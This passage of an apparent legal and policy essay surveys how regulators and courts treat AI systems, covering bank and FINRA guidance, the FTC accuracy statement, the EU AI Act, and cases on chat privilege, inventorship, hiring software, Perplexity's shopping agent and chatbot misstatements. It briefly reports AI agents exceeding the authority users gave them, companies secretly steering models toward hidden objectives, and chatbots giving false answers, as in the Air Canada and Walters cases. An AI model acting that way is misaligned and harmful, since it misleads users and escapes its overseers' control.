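The guidance therefore excludes the systems that banks probably had the most questions about, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises it for leaving bankers to decide for themselves how to handle agents. The agencies had a reasonable case for excluding these systems. A bank might use one language model to summarise contracts, draft letters and answer customers. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, calls such a system "the do-it-all machine". None of these tasks produces a quantitative estimate. A credit model's estimates can be checked against later defaults, but no later event shows whether a summary was right. Banks that used such a system still had to lend fairly and keep customers' data safe, but they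 had no agreed way to show that they had tested it properly.

The federal agencies planned to ask banks for information about generative AI and agents, but such a request imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026). Other authorities started to act. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

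In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework starts with a system's purpose, but uses the word in a new way, to mean the actions the system is permitted to take. The bank, not the system's maker, decides this purpose and can enforce it through the access it grants. The same language model can therefore have a narrow purpose in one department and a broader one in another.

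The OCC also suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach handles general-purpose models better than trying to list everything they might be used for. But it depends on banks knowing what access each system has, and the framework puts little pressure on them to find out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

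In its framework, the OCC wants examiners to look at how AI adds to familiar risks, such as bad loans and failed operations, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. This is close to treating AI as ordinary equipment. The agency used AI to help write the framework and noted that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### Brokers and technology-neutral rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, relies even more on existing duties. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, explains that its rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonable system for supervising its business. A firm that uses AI in that system may need to consider whether the model is accurate and reliable.

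A technology-neutral rule does not need a definition of AI that could go out of date. Regulators also do not have to decide what a general model is for, because the firm's duty is to its customers whatever software it uses. But such a rule gives a firm little practical guidance. FINRA therefore suggests practices such as testing before use, checking regularly for errors, storing prompts and outputs, and recording which version of the model the firm used and when. The version record matters because a firm that approved a model in March may be using a different one in June under the same product name.

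Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's report discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time. FINRA warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. General-purpose agents may also lack the specialised knowledge a financial task requires.

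Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, acknowledges in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that this could be a problem for supervision itself, since agents may lack the "transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". He describes firms exploring agents that watch for market manipulation and others that execute trades. His article creates no new requirements and repeats that the rules are technology neutral. Under such rules, a firm can still be held responsible for an agent's bad trade even if it has no workable way to prevent it.

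### What buyers expect

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The agency can therefore ask what a seller led a reasonable buyer to expect, without having to classify the product by its purpose. In July 2026 it applied this reasoning to AI in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, as part of a campaign against state AI laws. The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to publish the proposal.

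According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for or would expect, as accurately as the technology allows. Consumers rely on this, so a company may deceive them if it secretly trains its system to pursue another objective, such as an ideological one. Hallucinations alone don't count as deception, because nobody designed the system to produce them, but a company can still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

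A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other objective. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC reasons that the disclosure has to overcome both the company's marketing and the "inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

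This partly solves the problem of generality, because the FTC can treat a general chatbot's purpose as whatever the user is trying to do. The agency claims that more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept AI output without checking it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). If that is even roughly right, it weakens the assumption that users check and gives regulators more reason to police what companies promise.

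It is hard to tell when a company has distorted an output. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and civil liberties, objected in a joint filing that no neutral version of a language model exists. After its initial training on text, a model is not much use for answering questions until developers train it further, choosing what a good answer looks like. The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled examples. They call the concept incoherent for a language model as a whole, although individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong. The law firm ZwillGen similarly described accuracy as something developers build, rather than a default they suppress. It added that every current model steers users away from dangerous information, which the FTC presumably wants to continue.

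The objection is strong against a general "best output" standard but weaker against the FTC's clearest case, in which a company advertises a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to favour one party. That company would deceive its customers whether or not perfect neutrality is possible.

Civil rights and consumer groups objected to the examples the FTC chose. The agency worries that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI could push companies to distort accurate outputs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The hospital algorithm that used low spending as a sign of good health supports this objection, because correcting its bias made it better at finding sick people. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026)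 and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

In their joint objection, the three groups also dispute the FTC's claim about what consumers expect, saying they found no survey or complaint data behind it. The FTC itself quotes xAI advertising Grok as a companion for "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups take this as evidence that buyers choose among openly different products. They also argue that the FTC's statement violates the First Amendment, comparing it to a rule requiring newspapers with an undisclosed agenda to either change their editing or print a government-approved disclaimer.

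Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, reads the legal analysis more narrowly. He thinks it applies to claims *about* models and not to statements *by* them, so a company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked if it never implied otherwise. But the FTC suggests that every AI product carries an implied promise of neutrality. If that is right, a company with an undisclosed slant can't comply just by keeping quiet, and the disclaimer becomes nearly compulsory, as the three groups fear.

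Moriarty adds that the same reasoning could extend well beyond ideology. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, so a company that secretly made it favor the advertiser would also be deceiving them. That protection would be useful, but it would add regulation under an order meant to reduce it.

He finds the argument against state law much weaker. A company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had done to comply with Colorado's law. Colorado has also rewritten the law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's concern about state laws but urges restraint on the agency's own power. Its example is OpenAI making a model less flattering, which it regards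 as a subjective editorial decision.

A policy statement does not bind courts, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that the agency shouldn't be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

### Uses the maker disclaims

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Both statements can be sincere, but regulators who assess products by their intended purpose may give more weight to the second.

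In American law, a maker can't escape regulation just by printing a disclaimer, because the FDA can infer intent from advertising, design and the circumstances of sale. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's claims or functions can bring it under the agency's oversight. But an FDA regulation also protects the maker of a lawfully marketed device who merely knows that doctors use it for something else. That rule makes sense for a scalpel, because its maker can't observe or control how surgeons use it. The company behind a chatbot receives every question and can change how the system answers, so it has much less reason to disclaim responsibility for common uses.

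### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied almost entirely on a system's intended purpose, which the final law defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Besides their human oversight duties, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and test and document the system, while deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

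A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme until somebody gives it a purpose. Lawmakers dealt with this in two ways during the negotiations, which continued after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can become its provider and take on all the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information. But if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over its documentation, and the company may have to meet a provider's duties without it.

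Lawmakers also gave developers of general-purpose models duties that apply regardless of a model's purpose. Every developer must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also write technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of many open-source models are exempt from these last two duties.

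Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model.

Some of these duties already apply, but most of those based on purpose do not.

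| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | Applies since February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, with the same extra time for earlier models |
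| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers | Applies since August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Starts December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | Starts August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. So for now, the EU regulates these models more fully than the hiring software built on them, which is the reverse of the approach in the 2021 proposal.

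Even when every duty applies, the Act will leave some ordinary uses uncovered. Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a general chatbot about a lump under her skin. If its provider has never offered it for diagnosis, the chatbot is probably not a high-risk system. She isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. The developer may have evaluated the model for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, but the Act does not require anyone to test whether it gives her sound advice about the lump.

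## Four disputes that turn on whether AI is a tool

Regulators can often avoid deciding what an AI system is, because they ask what it is for or what a firm owes its customers. Judges and patent examiners sometimes have to decide. If an old rule treats a notebook differently from a conversation, or a microscope differently from a colleague, they must determine which one the system resembles. This has happened in American law over confidential chats, inventions, hiring and access to websites. In some of these disputes, the word "tool" mattered less than the commentary suggests.

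### Are chats with an AI system confidential?

American law offers people with legal problems two main kinds of secrecy. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a client who shares them with an outsider usually loses it. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. This protection is harder to lose, since a person generally waives it only by showing the material to the opponent or sharing it in a way likely to reach the opponent. But a court can override it if the other side has a substantial need for the material.

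In 2024, Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation. She had lawyers at first but was representing herself when Gilbarco demanded all documents about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Warner objected that she had used ChatGPT as a "drafting tool", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. A federal magistrate judge in Detroit refused the demand on 10 February 2026. The judge, Patti (2026), wrote in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

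That phrase made the order well known, but Patti had several other reasons. Gilbarco had filed its motion 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. Patti found the material irrelevant, or at best too marginal to justify the demand. Warner could claim work-product protection even though she represented herself, and she had not shown her chats to an adversary. Patti also agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would destroy the protection in nearly every modern drafting environment, and told the company that its preoccupation with her use of AI "needs to abate".

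On the same day in Manhattan, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Heppner was the former chairman of GWG Holdings, a financial company. When he learned he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

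A week later, in *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained the ruling with several comparisons, including one between Claude and a third party to whom Heppner had revealed his thoughts. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they typed, trained Claude on it and might disclose it to others, including government regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

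Some commentators had argued that using Claude is more like using an online word processor than like talking to someone. Rakoff replied that this comparison would only hurt Heppner, because nobody gains a privilege by using a word processor, and every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a professional who can lose their licence.

Rakoff also considered comparing Claude with a lawyer's assistant. In *Kovel*, a 1961 case, a federal appeals court had extended the privilege to an accountant who worked for a law firm. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have functioned like such a professional. On that view, whether the privilege covered a client's use of the same program could depend on who asked him to use it. Rakoff did not explain how the chats would then have been confidential, since the same privacy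 policy would have applied.

Rakoff rejected the work-product claim for a different reason. He held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, but Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff openly disagreed with a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge of his court that had protected a party's own material.

### What the label changed in Warner and Heppner

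Describing AI as a tool probably didn't decide either case, though the law firm Paul Weiss's comparison of the two rulings treats it as important to the outcome in *Warner*. If Patti had called ChatGPT a person, Warner would still have won, because that person was not her opponent and Gilbarco's motion was late. Heppner would still have lost if Rakoff had called Claude a tool, because the privilege requires communicating with a lawyer and he would have been communicating with no one. His work-product claim would also have failed, since his lawyers had not asked for the reports.

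The tool label could have mattered for the information that came from Heppner's lawyers. A client who types his lawyer's advice into a word processor to think it over has not obviously revealed it to anyone, even if the file is stored on a software company's server. Rakoff treated Claude as a third party, so typing the advice into it became a waiver. This part of his reasoning probably affects the most people, because many clients must have pasted a lawyer's letter into a chatbot and asked what it meant.

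Most of the difference between the two outcomes came from other facts. Heppner had lawyers, while Warner represented herself. Her case was civil, and Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which on its face includes a party's own notes. That rule does not apply in criminal cases such as Heppner's. Even so, the law firm McGuireWoods wrote in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) that Rakoff's rejection of the work-product claim was surprising.

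A Texas case helps separate these two facts. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a head of the plaintiff company had discussed the lawsuit with ChatGPT. Like Heppner, he wasn't acting as his own lawyer. But the case was civil, and the Texas rule covers material that a party prepares. According to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately, then on 3 June 2026 protected most of them and declined to follow *Heppner*. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* argues that the critical question is whether the user is also the advocate. *Tate Group* fits that explanation poorly and suggests that the wording of the rule matters more, though one trial ruling under one state's law is weak evidence.

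### Protection for a different reason

The most detailed opinion in favour of secrecy does not depend on AI being a tool. Archie Morgan represented himself in an employment case against V2X, which wanted to know what AI product he was using. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the civil rule can protect a self-represented person's preparation with AI. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's system, and that people do not give up all their privacy by having a Gmail account.

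Dominguez Braswell thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for AI than for email. A search engine "passively returns results", whereas developers design many AI products to engage people, invite candid disclosure and simulate empathy. Users therefore disclose more and reasonably expect some of it to stay private. Dominguez Braswell protected Morgan's chats partly because such systems are unlike an older tool, whereas Patti's reasons for protecting Warner's included that ChatGPT is a tool.

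She still ordered Morgan to name any AI product to which he had given V2X's confidential information. She also barred both sides from putting such information into an AI system unless the provider's contract met three conditions. The provider could not train on the material, could disclose it only where the service required, and had to let the user delete it. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap products, and that people without lawyers would suffer most.

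In New York, the plaintiffs in a business dispute tried to subpoena a self-represented defendant's prompts from OpenAI. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) blocked the subpoena on 4 June and found *Morgan* more persuasive than *Heppner*. She also warned the defendant that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and directed him to Part 161, the state rule that requires people to verify what they file.

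Courts have been less sympathetic to AI used during testimony. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, which Baker Donelson also describes, a self-represented woman kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath. When asked whether she was feeding it their questions, she invoked attorney-client privilege. The court barred the practice and told her that the privilege requires an attorney.

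Treating AI as a tool suggests that expert witnesses should disclose how they use it. An expert has to reveal her methods so that the other side can test them, and her instruments are part of her methods. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group suing Shell, to hand over the prompts its expert had used to narrow down Shell's documents. That order was on hold in July, according to Spencer Fane. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, though nobody had kept a complete record of them.

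The law remains unsettled. Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings in about four months, none of them from an appeals court. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* reports that judges are working around the dispute over whether AI is a "third party" or a "tool" by issuing orders on what parties may upload. Heppner's case could bring the question before an appeals court. A jury convicted him of fraud and related charges in May 2026. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

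### Who conceived the invention?

Only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022, a case about applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. Cases are harder when a person applies for a patent on something an AI system helped to find. The legal test is conception, which courts define as forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Other people can build and test the invention, but the inventor must conceive it.

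The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of February 2024 borrowed a test for people who invent something together. Under *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 decision, a joint inventor has to satisfy three conditions:

- She contributes in some significant way to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice.
- Her contribution is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
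- She does more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

The office applied these conditions to anyone who had worked with an AI system, separately for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). Someone who only gave the system a general goal had not contributed enough, but someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular kind of solution to a specific problem might have. Only recognising that the output was useful did not necessarily make someone an inventor.

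This approach was odd because the *Pannu* test is for sorting out credit among colleagues. Applying it to one person and a machine treated the machine somewhat like an unnamed colleague, even though AI could not be an inventor under the same guidance.

In November 2025 the office withdrew the 2024 guidance entirely. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same standard whether or not an inventor used AI. It calls AI systems "tools used by human inventors" and likens them to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It keeps the *Pannu* test for inventions with more than one human contributor. If one person worked with an AI system, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention. The office presented the change as carrying out a presidential order to promote American leadership in AI.

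Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The model returns a structure nobody has described before and a way to make it. She makes the molecule, and it works. Under the 2024 guidance, she would have had trouble claiming the molecule based on her request alone, although difficult laboratory work might have helped her. Under the 2025 guidance, somebody has to determine when she formed the idea.

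She may have formed the idea when she read and understood the structure, because from then on she had a complete idea in mind. Patent law has long allowed inventors to rely on luck and machinery. A chemist who runs thousands of compounds through an automated test doesn't know in advance which will work, and courts accept that in unpredictable fields an inventor may not have conceived an invention until an experiment succeeded.

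The other answer is that reading an idea is different from forming one. If a colleague had shown the chemist the same structure, she would have learned of the invention from its inventor and could not have patented it as her own. The comparison with laboratory equipment is weakest here, because a spectrometer measures a sample the chemist chose, while in this example the model selected the molecule.

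Calling the model a tool means that it can't be the inventor, but it doesn't show that the chemist is. If she did not conceive the molecule, nobody did, and nobody can hold a valid patent on it. This problem resembles a responsibility gap, except that it concerns credit instead of blame.

The patent office will seldom have to decide this question, because it presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. But a competitor accused of infringing the patent has good reason to argue in court that the named inventor conceived nothing, and the office's guidance does not bind the judge. The best evidence would often be the chemist's prompts. The work-product doctrine would probably not protect them if she wrote them for research rather than to prepare for a lawsuit.

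### Is the seller of screening software an employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in northern California.

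Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents. Workday argued that it only sold tools, which its customers set up and used to make their own decisions. If selling tools made it an agent, any software company might have to answer for its customers' hiring. Mobley argued that the employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, and the federal agency that enforces these laws supported him.

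In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed, assuming, as judges do at that stage of a lawsuit, that the facts in the complaint were true. She asked whether employers had delegated to Workday a function they traditionally perform, and rejecting applicants is plainly one. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, whose seller does not become an agent because a manager used it to sort applicants. She also saw no reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it, since that could gut the discrimination laws.

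The line between applying criteria and taking part in a decision is hard to draw in practice. A spreadsheet formula can reject every applicant who lacks a degree, even at two in the morning, but the employer who wrote the formula made that decision. A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to past successful employees applies a standard that nobody at the employer wrote. Most products probably fall between these two, and a court would need to know how each customer set up the software and whether its recruiters ever looked at the rejected applications.

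The alleged agent was Workday, a company that can pay damages. Lin did not hold that its software was an agent, and the software could still be a tool. The parties were in effect arguing about whose tool it was when it rejected Mobley. Treating Workday as an agent adds a defendant without releasing the employers, who remain responsible for their own hiring.

Lin dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency and the claim that it had discriminated on purpose, but let a disparate impact claim proceed. Under disparate impact law, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification can be unlawful, whatever anyone intended. The assumption that every act traces to someone's intention therefore matters less here than in most areas of law.

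In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software had been involved in 1.1 billion rejections in that time. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies. She also did not settle in 2024 whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent, because she assumed for that motion that Mobley's description of the software was accurate.

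### Who visits the website?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. A customer logged in to her own Amazon account can tell the Assistant to find and buy an item. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

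Amazon sued in November 2025 under a similar California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which forbids accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Everyone agreed that the customers could visit Amazon, but the two sides disputed whether the customers' permission covered the Assistant or whether it was a separate visitor that needed its own. A shop can turn away a personal shopper even if it welcomes the customer who sent him, but it would be strange to let a customer in and exclude her reading glasses.

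Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The district court largely agreed and on 9 March 2026 granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation and that permission from Amazon's customers was no substitute. The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in 2016, when it held that Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media accounts in one place, broke the same federal law by continuing to access Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

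The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold and then vacated it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The court concluded that Perplexity probably does not "access" Amazon's computers. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes the ruling, the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's AI tool. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's broader reading of the law. Because the court treated the user as the one accessing the computers, Amazon's refusal to give Perplexity permission no longer mattered for this claim.

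The court relied on how the product works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The court inferred that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it depends on the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

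That inference shows that the Assistant is not a visitor in its own right, which is only part of the conclusion. The user chose the errand, but if Perplexity's servers decide where to click, the same fact could suggest that Perplexity is visiting Amazon along with her. The argument for calling it her visit would be weaker if the agent ran entirely on Perplexity's computers, or if she had told it a month earlier to buy whatever the household needed.

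The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had already called the district court's ruling "a shockingly poor effort". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the appeals court appears to have agreed. The appeals court was more cautious than McCarthy. At the hearing in June, one judge had worried about the unintended consequences of applying such an old law to AI. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court limited its ruling to the evidence so far and set no broader principles on AI agents or on liability under other laws. The court also found that an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology.

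The case went back to the district court. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw.

### One system, several answers

Workday and Perplexity made much the same argument, that the customer had acted and they had only supplied the means. Lin would not dismiss Mobley's case on that ground, while the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind her court, accepted a version of it. The rulings are compatible because the statutes set different tests. The test in discrimination law is who carries out an employer's functions, which an employer can share with a contractor. The test in the anti-hacking law is who accesses a computer, and the appeals court, on the evidence it had, treated only the user as doing so.

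A single language model could therefore count as a tool in one part of a company and not in another. If a manager representing herself in a civil lawsuit uses it to plan her case, a court following *Warner* would treat the chats like her notes. When a chemist asks it for a molecule, the patent office regards it as laboratory equipment. The recruiters use a screening service that runs on the same model, and the service's vendor may be the company's agent. If the manager had a lawyer and asked the model about a letter from that lawyer, Rakoff's reasoning would make the model a third party, and she might lose the privilege.

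None of these answers is much of a precedent for the others. The judge in *Warner*, for example, had to decide whether ChatGPT was Warner's adversary. He had no reason to consider who is responsible when software rejects a job applicant, so his ruling would give little support to a software vendor that cited it in a hiring case.

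## Whose statement is an AI's answer?

Workday and Perplexity each argued that their customers had acted, not the companies themselves. When an AI system gives a false answer, the company behind it can go further and argue that nobody has stated anything. If output is inert, an answer is only raw material, like rough notes, and a reader who relies on it or repeats it is responsible for what follows.

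Companies support this view with the defence that users can check. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Readers know that AI systems make mistakes.
2. Readers can verify an answer before they rely on it or repeat it.
3. A company that gives such readers an unverified answer has not asserted that it is true.
4. Even if the company has asserted something, a reader who skips the check causes the resulting harm herself.
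5. Therefore the company is not responsible for the harm.

If the company has asserted nothing, nobody can sue it over the answer. Blaming the reader for not checking protects the company less, because it mainly defeats claims by readers. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have each considered parts of this defence and reached different results.

### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced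 fare within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, awarded Moffatt $650.88 plus interest and fees for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Because the claimant has to prove reliance, the company can't use it as an excuse unless it was unreasonable.

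Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, but that was how Rivers described what the argument implied, since Air Canada had not explained it. Rivers treated the chatbot as equipment and held its owner responsible, as judges did with billing computers in the 1970s.

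Checking the chatbot's answer would have been very easy, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers still saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and no way for Moffatt to have known which part to trust. The airline wrote the policy and ran the chatbot, so it could have compared them itself.

The decision has limited weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may not go beyond that law at all, because the chatbot may itself have been pre-programmed. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT was released. The airline also claimed that its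 contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a company can exclude liability in writing.

### A reader who did not believe the answer

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked for a summary. According to AEI, a US think tank, ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it could not open the link or reach the internet, and that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real complaint contained no such accusation. ABA Journal reports that Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

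Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the order at length.

Cason's first ground was that the summary had no defamatory meaning. She wrote that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to state "actual facts" about Walters without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". As a member of the foundation's board and a longtime friend of Walters, he was also unusually well placed to doubt the accusation.

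Walters replied, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public as a research tool, and people expect a research tool to give them facts. This was a reasonable reply, and it used the tool framing against the developer. If ChatGPT is useful for research, its users must generally be entitled to take its answers as claims about the world.

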